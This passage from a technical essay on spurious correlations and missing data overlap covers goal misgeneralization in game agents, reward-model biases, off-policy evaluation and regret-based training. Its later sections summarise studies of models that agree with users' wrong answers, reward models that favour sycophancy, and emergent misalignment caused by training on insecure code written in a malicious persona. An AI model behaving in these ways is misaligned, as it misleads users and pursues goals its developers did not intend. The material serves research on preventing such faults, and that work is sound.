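| Trimming to 0.1–0.9 | No cases left | No cases left |

Both destinations in a level have the same overlap weight, so we can apply the weights to whole levels. Distinguishing levels then make up half of the weighted training set. If an agent loses L in each distinguishing level by pursuing the proxy, the weighting raises its average training loss from αL to L/2. This could solve the problem of tolerance. With α at 0.1% and L at 1, training could leave the unweighted loss of 0.001 uncorrected, but not the weighted loss of 0.5.

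Weighting can't make up for a lack of variety, though. At α = 0.1%, a set of 10,000 levels contains only ten distinguishing levels, and weighting makes each count 999 times as much as an ordinary one. A large network might memorise where the coin is in those ten levels and run to the right in all the others.

Machine-learning researchers use similar methods against spurious correlations, patterns that predict the right answer in training but have no reliable connection to it. A standard test uses photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the methods. Group DRO divides the data into groups, such as landbirds on water, and trains the model to do as well as possible on the group where it performs worst. Just Train Twice first trains a model in the ordinary way, then trains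 again with more weight on the cases the first model got wrong.

The groups in group DRO correspond to the cells of an overlap table, so someone has to record the spurious feature. Just Train Twice works without that record by upweighting the examples that a first model gets wrong. An agent that always runs right makes no mistakes in the original CoinRun levels, so there would be no examples to upweight.

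No choice of weights helps when α is 0. Let A_i be the return from pursuing the coin in training level i, and let B_i be the return from running to the end. Weighted training compares Σw_iA_i with Σw_iB_i. When α is 0, A_i equals B_i in every level, so the two sums are equal whatever the weights.

Even with some overlap, it may be a mistake to fix the weights before training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reweighted preference data for a reward model. They edited each preferred answer to neutralise surface features such as formatting and wordiness, without changing its main content. If the edit greatly changed the reward model's score for the answer, or reversed its preference, the comparison got less weight. The researchers varied how often they recalculated the weights for a model with 4 billion parameters:

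| When the researchers calculated the weights | Accuracy on RM-Bench | Accuracy on its hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Before training | 66.4% | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| Throughout training | 73.1% | 50.0% |

Weights fixed in advance did worse than no weights. The researchers attribute this to the reward model not yet having learned which features to rely on, so its early reactions picked out the wrong comparisons. This is an indirect warning about overlap weights, which are also fixed in advance but come from counting features in the data rather than from an untrained reward model's reactions.

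### Randomising the goal

Only new data can fill an empty cell, but a small amount may be enough. Adding 102 distinguishing levels to 10,000 CoinRun levels with α at 0 would raise α to 1%, and adding 1,112 would raise it to 10%. Those are roughly the shares that standard training needed in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' dish maze and corner maze. Designers can also add a few varied levels and then give them more weight.

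New levels that vary only the end wall would still have the coin at the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random separates it from every feature of the level that was set before the coin was placed, including features nobody thought to list. Randomised trials have the same advantage because, as Matsouaka and Zhou explain, randomisation makes the treatment groups comparable, on average, in both measured and unmeasured features.

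Placing the coin at random does not separate it from features that come with it, such as its colour. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the yellow line already appeared in random places, and the designers would have had to vary the line itself to separate colour from shape.

Preference data has the same limitation. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* describes random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative group of people as the gold standard. This would stop people who care about harmlessness from seeing only provocative prompts. But the features of a response would still be correlated. Complete answers are rarely succinct, for example, so a random sample of answers will contain few that are both. This is one reason the paper recommends deliberately varying such features.

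### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of a text and an edited version that ideally differs in only one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests such edits as a remedy for five biases in reward models: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers looked for comparisons in which neither answer showed a given bias. They had a language model rewrite the rejected answer to add the bias, then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer over the rewritten one.

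Reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of evaluations, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the biased version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with almost no change in general performance. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), and only slightly for length (3.4 points).

However, a reward model could get all of these new pairs right by learning only that jargon is bad, because the losing answer is always both the one people had already rejected and the one with jargon. The new data contradicts the proxy that jargon is good but is consistent with the proxy that jargon is bad. To rule out both, the data would also need good answers with jargon that beat bad answers without it.

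Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, edit the qualities that should matter instead of the biases. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse. The direction of the edit determines which version should win.
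3. The method pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie, because neither answer is any use for that question.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original data.

Crome doesn't require anyone to list the proxies, which is a considerable advantage. One 9-billion-parameter model reached 81.2% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark with ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier augmentation method and 87.8% with Crome. Crome also beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 tests that change an answer's surface without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it. However, it did worse than the earlier method on difficult chat questions in three of six comparisons.

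The main danger is that an edit changes more than it should. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that making an answer clearer may also change its length, so the new pairs could teach the model to judge answers by length. As with the coin and its colour, the unwanted feature comes with the wanted one. The tied pairs are meant to counter this. If a short answer and a long one are equally useless for a question, the model should learn not to reward length alone. Every version of the method with tied or neutral pairs did better than the version without them.

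This protection could still fail because the tied pairs all involve irrelevant questions. A reward model might learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic but still reward it when the answer is on topic. Crome's results on edited answers suggest this didn't happen on a large scale. The paper proves that the number of examples needed grows only slowly with the number of spurious features, but the proof assumes that editing one of an answer's good qualities leaves its spurious features unchanged.

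Even a careful edit may not isolate one feature. Ravuru and Srivastava edited a pair of sentences about temples in Nepal that contrasted absolute words such as "all" and "neither". Their edit kept the contradiction but removed four overlapping patterns, including two that involved negation. The edited pair is useful for training a classifier not to rely on any of the four patterns, but it can't show which one the classifier was using.

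### Correlations absent from the new data

Developers can't write pairs for every proxy, so it would help if practice with some correlations taught a model to resist others. The SpuriVerse benchmark tests this with questions about images. Yang and colleagues started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and used the model and human reviewers to find errors caused by misleading associations. In one case, GPT-4o took an umbrella as a sign of rain although the sun was shining. They generated images with and without each misleading feature, and kept the 124 correlations where the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

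They then fine-tuned models on some of the correlations and tested them on others. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that answers questions about images.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on unseen correlations | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading images | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% |
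| Synthetic misleading images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Extra training on ordinary questions didn't help, so the improvement came from the misleading images. Similarly, a second model rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on unseen correlations but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of looking past shortcuts, and that they normally depend on shortcuts for part of their accuracy. Both results could also arise if the models learned to avoid obvious answers, which are always wrong in the misleading images. That rule would work on unseen misleading images but fail on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. Models trained on the mixed set, which contains both kinds of image, lost less accuracy on ordinary images but also improved less on unseen correlations. The test of unseen correlations is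 also small, with about 25 original images in each held-out set.

### Choosing which cases to ask about

Labels are often harder to get than cases, so in active learning people label the cases expected to most reduce a model's uncertainty. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested this on reward models that confuse the goal with something correlated with it.

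The experiments use six small grid-world tasks. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal while holding a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success just as accurately as reaching the goal does. In the other three tasks, the goal has a misleading position or colour in 90% of training environments.

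The IMPEC method keeps a range of plausible reward models and looks for a recorded run whose ranking would most narrow that range. A run that stops halfway is a good candidate, because a model that rewards calm water would rank it highly and a model that rewards reaching the goal would not. A person places the run in an ordered list by comparing it with others, and its position implies a preference between it and nearly every other run on the list. The table shows the average true return, over five random seeds, of agents trained on the learned rewards.

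| Task | Standard method | IMPEC | Information gain from single pairs | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 14.7 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.5 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The last two columns show earlier active methods, which were often statistically indistinguishable from the standard method. Results differed between methods mainly because of how many of the five seeds learned the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence for IMPEC's advantage as not particularly strong.

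IMPEC also chooses only from recorded runs. If every run in the collection went straight to the goal, both kinds of reward model would rank them alike, so no query would be informative. Like reweighting, this selection makes better use of rare cases but can't supply missing ones. Later researchers have tried to overcome this limit by creating new cases, as Crome does, or by asking people for more than a choice. In Hwang and colleagues' cube experiments, for example, people's stated reasons separated size from colour when none of the comparisons did.

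### Labelling the new cases

New cases help only if their labels follow the intended goal. This is easy to ensure in CoinRun, because the game's code rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is. It is harder in preference learning, because the label comes from a person or a model that may share the bias the new cases are meant to correct.

Suppose the original data fit the intended goal and the proxy equally well, and developers add cases where the two goals imply different labels. Which goal fits the combined data better then depends only on the new labels. If 20% of them follow the proxy, the data still favour the intended goal, though less clearly than if every new label were correct. If 60% do, the combined data favour the proxy, whereas the original data favoured neither goal.

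Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, faced a version of this problem. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. Their reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person, so using its scores directly would have passed the bias on to the language model. To avoid this, they swapped the demographic words so that the responses to both prompts could be scored under the same prompt, then trained the language model to make the average scores equal. They report that this reduced differences between groups and preserved response quality.

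The researchers also had to decide which pairs should get equal treatment, because swapping a word doesn't show whether the change should affect the answer. If a patient's sex matters to a medical question, for instance, the correct answers differ. They labelled each pair according to a policy they developed with domain experts.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* replaced judgement with a fixed rule that the biased answer in each new pair was worse. The reward models' disagreement with people then rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the models had preferred lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. Matching people's choices may not be the right aim for sycophancy, but the rule also penalised lists, which people often wanted.

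Labels are more dependable where a program can check them. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) creates training data for models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. It starts with a correct chain and replaces one step with a conclusion that does not follow from the facts and rules available at that point, so the location of the first error is known without anyone having to judge it. The method also recalculates the later steps from the false conclusion so the chain stays coherent. Otherwise, a model might learn to detect the break in the argument rather than the error, and the new data would introduce a new proxy.

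## What changes in reinforcement learning

In the hospital example, each patient received one treatment, and the statistician's analysis did not change the records. A reinforcement learner makes many choices in a row and usually collects its own data, so its choices affect what it sees next. Overlap therefore has to hold over sequences of actions, and a check before training can describe the levels but not the experience the agent will have in them.

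### Covering actions and separating goals

Researchers often want to know how a new policy would perform when they only have records of an older one. Working this out from the records is known as off-policy evaluation, and it needs less overlap than estimating a treatment effect. Oberst and colleagues adapt OverRule to this task by redefining the bounded-propensity set for a policy π:

B(π) = {x : P(T = t | X = x) > ε for every treatment t that π might choose at x}.

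The data only need to contain the treatments that the policy would use. Suppose the hospital, which treats all its severely ill patients and half of its mildly ill ones, is considering treating only the severe cases. Its records can show how that policy would perform, because they include treated severe patients and untreated mild ones. They still can't show the drug's effect on severe patients, because no severe patient went without it.

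In reinforcement learning, this kind of overlap means that the data contain the actions a policy would take, which we can call action coverage. Goal misgeneralization depends on whether the situations separate the intended goal from a proxy. Two imagined versions of CoinRun show that either can hold without the other:

- An agent presses buttons at random in the original levels. Given enough time, it tries every action in every position it can reach, so action coverage is complete. But the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the distinguishing share α is 0 and the reward can't favour either goal.
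- The designers put the coin on a side path in half the levels, but all the recorded data come from an agent that always runs right. The levels now separate the two goals, and the records show that reaching the end earns nothing when the coin is elsewhere. But no recorded run takes the side path, so the records can't show how a policy that did so would perform.

### Long sequences

A standard method of off-policy evaluation, importance sampling, gives each recorded run a weight. The weight is a product over all the steps in the run:

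w = ∏ π(a_t | s_t) / π_D(a_t | s_t).

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the recorded action, π is the new policy and π_D is the policy that produced the data. The estimate is the average over runs of each run's weight times its return. If the new policy always chooses the same action in a given state, a run gets a weight of zero unless its action at every step matches the one the new policy would choose.

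Overlap can therefore be good at each step but very poor over the whole sequence. The table gives the expected number of matching runs out of 10,000, for two rates at which the old policy chooses the new policy's action.

| Steps in the run | Old policy agrees 90% of the time | Old policy agrees 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 3,487 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,216 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 52 | Effectively none |

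If the behavior policy agrees with the target policy 90% of the time at each step, only about 0.5% of runs still match after 50 steps, or about 52 runs in 10,000. The matching runs all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is also about 52. Yet in a propensity plot of the individual steps, every score would fall between 0.05 and 0.95.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found this problem in records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, a policy had to choose one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The test set contained 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action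 matched only 167 patients.

The few matching patients can also be unrepresentative. One estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others because the only patients who matched it were those who had needed no treatment. The learning algorithm made a related mistake when it recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of them had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. As in the hospital example, there were no data on what happened without treatment, so the algorithm relied on an optimistic guess.

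Guo (2017) notes in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that the data needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. One proposed remedy is to evaluate policies that choose extended courses of action instead of single steps. If a run contained only five such choices and the policies agreed on each 90% of the time, 59% of runs would match. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) instead shortens the product of importance ratios by leaving out states with a negligible effect on the result.

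### Covering states instead of sequences

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use an example to show that whole sequences are often the wrong thing to count. The task has one state and two actions, and the recorded agent chose between the actions at random. There are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 actions, or about 10¹⁵, so importance sampling would need an enormous dataset to evaluate a policy that always takes the first action. But evaluating that policy only requires knowing what each action does, which can be learned from a moderate number of records.

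With importance sampling, the upper bound on the estimation error is roughly proportional to √((C_A)^H / n), where n is the number of recorded runs, H is the number of steps in a run, and C_A is the largest ratio of the evaluated policy's probability of taking an action to that of the policy that collected the data. With a method that learns the value of each state and action, the bound is roughly proportional to √(C_π / n), where n is the number of recorded steps. C_π is the largest value of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a), the ratio of how often the evaluated policy visits a state and takes an action there to how often that pair appears in the data. In the example, (C_A)^H is 2⁵⁰ and C_π is 2.

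The value-based method requires a state that captures everything about the past that affects the future, and a family of value functions that meets a demanding technical condition. The choice of state can greatly change what is learned. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 states, then repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the learned treatments agreed with the original ones only 26% of the time.

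An overlap check for a reinforcement learner should compare features of situations rather than whole runs, because a check on whole runs will find missing overlap in almost every long task. Preference data have the same problem, since exact texts almost never overlap but their underlying features can.

Jiang and Xie also give a coverage measure for linear models, φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄, where φ̄ is the average feature vector at the places a policy visits and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. If the measure is infinite, the policy relies on a combination of features that never varies in the data. We can go beyond their paper and apply the measure to the simplified CoinRun table, where the features in φ are whether a destination has the coin and whether it is the right-hand end.

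| Distinguishing share α | Coverage of fetching the coin when it is at the end | Coverage of fetching the coin when it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 100.5 |
| 0 | 2 | Infinite |

The formulas are 4/(2 − α) for the middle column and 2/(α(2 − α)) for the last. A coverage check normally tests the environment that produced the data, so the original CoinRun levels would score 2 and pass. The problem appears only if someone runs the check on levels where the coin has moved.

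### Agents that gather their own data

Unlike an agent that learns from fixed records, an agent that learns by acting can try actions that are missing from its data. But in CoinRun, the agent's actions don't affect where the level generator puts the coin, so exploration leaves α at 0.

Learning can also open new gaps. In the dish maze, an episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either the dish or the cheese. If the two are apart in 1% of levels, and the mouse has learned to go to the dish in 99% of those, it reaches a separate cheese in only one episode in 10,000. The mouse still gets some corrective evidence, because it earns nothing at an empty dish, but it rarely experiences going to the cheese instead. Counting training levels in advance would not reveal this change, because α would stay at 1% throughout.

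### Minimax regret

If exploration can't create distinguishing levels, training could search for them instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue for a form of training that does this without anyone first naming the proxy. It relies on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent actually gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is expected return, as before, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that always goes to the corner has low regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is somewhere else. An adversary that picks levels to maximise the mouse's regret will therefore move the cheese away from the corner, and will keep doing so until the mouse learns to follow the cheese.

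Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest when the adversary chooses the worst mix of levels for it. The researchers' Theorem 2 covers any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. In deployment, the return of such a policy is within ε of the best possible. The proof is short:

1. The deployment levels are one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so regret in deployment can't exceed worst-case regret.
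2. By assumption, the policy's worst-case regret is at most ε above the lowest achievable.
3. The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could act perfectly in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0.
4. Regret in deployment is then at most ε, so the return is within ε of the best.

Neither the proxy goal nor α appears in this argument. Standard training, by contrast, can leave a proxy-seeking policy in place if levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the true goal are rare enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy whose return is within ε of the best under every mix of levels must satisfy the minimax condition. If the adversary finds only levels within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

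The guarantee can weaken much more if the agent can't observe everything relevant. Suppose some mazes hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong one ends the episode. No policy can keep worst-case regret below about 0.5, because the agent can only guess. A policy that also lost 0.5 in every ordinary maze would still satisfy the minimax condition, so the objective would not favor a better one. The researchers point to a 2024 refinement of the objective that could address this.

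The adversary has to maximise regret rather than minimise return. An adversary that minimised return could wall off the cheese, and the agent would learn nothing because every policy would score zero. In experiments, agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary levels. An impossible level has zero regret, so a regret-maximising adversary has no reason to choose it.

### Searching for levels

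Real training can only approximate this objective. *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, a 2025 paper, describes the methods that do so as a game between a teacher that proposes levels and a student that trains on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two of these methods with domain randomization, which is standard training on a fixed mix of levels.

Prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In about two-thirds of its rounds, it draws new levels from the fixed mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret. In the other rounds, it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates. The method can make rare levels much more common in training, but it can't use a level that the generator never produces.

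ACCEL adds a third step. After training on a batch of stored levels, it makes 12 small random edits to each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but an edited copy of a distinguishing level usually remained distinguishing, so ACCEL could fill its store with variations of a single rare level.

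Both methods need to know the best possible return in a level. The researchers tried two ways of getting it:

- The oracle-latest estimator calculates it exactly. In the mazes, it finds the shortest path to the cheese, and in Keys and Chests it compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting the objects.
- The max-latest estimator uses the highest return that any run has achieved in that level so far. This needs no special knowledge of the game.

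Each then subtracts the current agent's average return.

### What the search achieved

The regret-based methods generally needed a much smaller share of distinguishing levels than domain randomization did to avoid misgeneralization. In the corner maze, standard training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing, while every regret-based method was robust at 1% and some were robust below that. ACCEL with exact regret avoided misgeneralization in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%, or one distinguishing level in 100,000 in the fixed mix.

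The results were much worse when the regret estimates were poor. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return in one by chance, and without a high return the estimator understates what was possible. ACCEL's extra freedom then became a disadvantage, because the biased estimates distorted its choice of levels even more than they did in prioritized level replay.

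Some agents that did well overall still failed in particular situations. When the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, an agent failed at some positions although it succeeded at others nearby. Regret-based training also took about twice as long as standard training.

At α = 0, the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, so the search worked only if its edits could create them. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere did so and filled its store with distinguishing levels. In another version, each edited level was distinguishing only with probability α. This version did worse than the main one because most edits to a rare distinguishing level turned it back into an ordinary one.

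Moving the cheese is also how a designer would fix the training set by hand, and anyone who can write that edit could have placed the cheese randomly from the start. The search saves effort when designers can let it edit everything in a level without knowing which part matters.

Larger environments make the search harder. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent could walk around the door, so few mazes taught it to use the key. Methods that rely on sampling random mazes fell behind as the mazes grew from 13 × 13 squares to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21. A trained generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it did better, though training took about four times as long. The study concerned a missing skill rather than a wrong goal, but levels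 that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one could become hard to find for the same reason.

### What the search assumes

Minimax regret training assumes that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the search finds them. This assumption is reasonable in a game or a good simulator, but not for a system that learns from old medical records.

It also assumes that the reward is correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases. An agent doing what the designers wanted could then have high regret according to the faulty reward, and a search for high regret would select those levels and train the agent out of the right behaviour.

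An alternative is to diagnose the problem first. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 Turbo recorded runs from a maze in which the cheese always lay in or near the upper right corner, and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the training did not separate the cheese from its location. This suggests that a language model might find proxies nobody has listed, although the example was already well known and may have been in the model's training data.

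The researchers then tried to repair the agent without training it in new mazes. They recorded 158 of its runs with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on those choices. They continued training the agent in the original mazes with this new reward. Its behaviour improved in most versions where the cheese's position had varied somewhat during training, but not in the version where the cheese was always in the same place. There, an agent that goes to the corner and one that goes to the cheese behave identically in every training maze, so a better reward model does little to favour one over the other.

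### High regret as a warning

The distinguishing share already depends on regret, because it is the fraction of levels where a hypothetical agent pursuing a named proxy could have high regret. Designers can estimate it before training. Once they have a real agent, they can measure its regret directly without naming a proxy.

Researchers have used regret this way to test finished agents. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) describes MADRID, a method that repeatedly alters situations in a football game and keeps those where a trained policy has high regret compared with a reference policy. The method revealed varied strategic mistakes by TiZero, a strong football-playing system. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID as a way to examine a policy after training.

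High regret also has causes other than a wrong goal. Early in training, nearly every level has high regret because the agent has few skills. An agent that gets lost in a difficult maze can have the same regret as one that goes straight to an empty corner. To tell them apart, someone has to watch what the agent does or measure how well it achieves a suspected proxy.

Exact regret is rarely available, which is the main practical difficulty. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common substitutes on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the agent's estimates of future reward from the best return so far in a level. Positive value loss averages how far results exceed the agent's expectations and ignores shortfalls. The researchers found that such scores track the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so a high score often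 marks a level the agent has already mastered. True regret worked well in settings where they could calculate it.

They instead propose training on levels with high learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Mead and colleagues propose maximised negative advantage, which is high when an agent reaches a promising position and then does worse than expected. To avoid rewarding impossible levels, they set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

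All these scores can miss an agent that always pursues a proxy. In an imagined level of the dish maze, the cheese is 20 steps away and the agent always goes to the empty dish, and reaching it ends the episode. The following values come from applying each definition to this case.

| Score | Value in this level |
|---|---|
| Exact regret | 0.98 |
| Max-latest estimate | 0 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0 or below |
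| Positive value loss | About 0 |
| Learnability | 0 |
| Maximised negative advantage | 0 |

The practical scores depend on the agent sometimes succeeding, or at least doing better than expected, and this agent does neither. Real agents explore, so they sometimes reach the cheese by accident. The max-latest estimator then stores that return, which may be why it worked better in the mazes than in Keys and Chests.

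Maximised negative advantage might do better if designers knew that every level was solvable and removed the rule that sets the scores of unsolved levels to zero. In CoinRun, the critic assigned the highest values to positions near the end wall. An agent that missed a moved coin would reach one of those positions and then receive no reward, and the score measures this kind of shortfall from the critic's prediction. Nobody has tested the score for this purpose.

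Rutherford and colleagues also have a better way to look for rare failures than averaging over all levels. They run an agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, select the small percentage where it does worst, and rerun it on those so that bad luck doesn't distort the result. If 1% of the levels were distinguishing and the agent followed the proxy, most of the worst 1% would probably be distinguishing levels.

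Developers could run this kind of test earlier by training a small pilot agent before the main system. They could search for levels where the pilot has high regret, then use a decision tree to describe what those levels have in common. In the corner maze, the tree should show that the cheese is away from the corner in those levels, which would reveal the proxy without anyone having listed it. But if the search can only build levels with the cheese in the corner, the pilot's regret will be low everywhere and the test will give no warning.

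## What changes in fine-tuning language models

Designers can rewrite a game's level generator or search it for levels that separate two goals, but fine-tuning usually starts from a fixed set of examples that someone wrote, generated or selected for a purpose. Those choices determine which combinations of features appear, and a filter meant to clean the data can remove every example on which two lessons the model might learn would lead to different outputs.

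### How curation removes overlap

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, removed overlap on purpose to create models with a known fault. The models had to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The researchers filtered out all positive reviews that didn't mention ambiance and all negative reviews that did.

| | Positive review | Negative review |
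|---|---|---|
| Mentions ambiance | Kept | Removed |
| Does not mention ambiance | Removed | Kept |

This left 4,038 reviews for training, and the test set contained 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern. As in CoinRun, two cells of the table are empty. Counting the reviews in each cell would reveal this before training if someone had listed ambiance as a feature. The study can't show how often such a gap causes the fault, because it excluded runs in which fine-tuning did not produce it.

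A similar gap can arise from the wording of the examples. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 21,606 facts, such as which country a place is in. Each subject area had its own sentence template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The models then had to complete facts phrased in either the familiar template or one from another subject area.

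| Model size (parameters) | Familiar template | Template from another subject area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

The facts were the same, so the models had come to depend on the template. Given the familiar template with key words swapped for their opposites, the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

Shaib and colleagues also define a check that needs only the data. A template is suspect if it is much more frequent in one subject area than in the dataset overall. For example, if there were four equally large subject areas, each with its own single template, every template would have a frequency of 100% in its own area and 25% overall. The check works here because the dataset contains several subject areas to compare.

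### Features that never vary

The insecure-code dataset that Betley and colleagues used to demonstrate emergent misalignment in 2025 has a gap that is harder to find. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) trace this gap to the instructions for generating the examples, which asked for code with subtle, hidden vulnerabilities, as if a malicious programmer were concealing them. Every example therefore combines the task of writing vulnerable code with the persona of someone who means harm.

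| | Malicious persona | Any other persona |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | All 6,000 examples | No cases |
| Anything else | No cases | No cases |

A model can fit these examples by learning to write insecure code, or by learning to behave like a malicious character in general. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call the task and the persona "statistically indistinguishable" in this dataset. They describe the problem as confounding, with the curator's intent as the common cause of both. Their account can also be interpreted as a case of missing overlap, because every example has the same persona, so recording it would not help separate the persona from the task. This interpretation is not a published result.

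Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same insecure code with an educational framing, and the broad misalignment did not appear. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear with secure code either. This suggests that the implied intent mattered more than the code. But the educational dataset has just as many empty cells as the original, because its insecure code always comes with an educational purpose. An overlap check that counted empty cells would therefore give both insecure-code datasets the same warning, though only one made models broadly misaligned.

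Researchers still disagree about why the misalignment spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona the model already had, the model responds to the intent or context that the data imply, or something about the training process is responsible. Missing overlap fits the first two explanations well, because without overlap a model can learn the broad lesson as well as the narrow one.

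Many checks within the dataset would not give any warning at all. Let S be 1 if an example has the malicious persona, and let X be any other feature. Since S is always 1, the covariance of the two is

E[S·X] − E[S]·E[X] = E[X] − E[X] = 0.

A search for suspicious correlations would therefore find none involving the persona. The template check of Shaib and colleagues would compare the persona's frequency among the insecure-code examples with its frequency in the whole dataset, and both would be 100%. A propensity model would have only one group, so it would have nothing to predict.

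Someone who thought to list the persona as a feature could see that it never varies. But many other features of a dataset never vary either. The examples may all be in English, polite and shorter than a page. Most of these constants are harmless, and the dataset alone doesn't show which ones are dangerous.

Africa and Mani built another dataset with this fault. It contained about 20 examples in which a user correctly gives the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. When tested, models trained on these examples tended to confirm wrong answers too. Every example fits both the intended lesson, to confirm correct answers, and the proxy, to agree with the user. The user's correctness never varies, unlike the ambiance in the reviews, so there are no groups to compare.

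### Comparing with outside data

A feature that is constant within a dataset can still differ between that dataset and others, so comparing them can reveal it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues deliberately built a politically skewed dataset from financial discussions on Reddit. From 16,358 documents, they took all 2,385 that a language model had classified as right-leaning, plus 1,022 neutral ones. Right-leaning documents made up 70% of the training set but only 15% of the original pool. Anyone who compared the two would notice the skew, as long as they had classified the documents by political slant.

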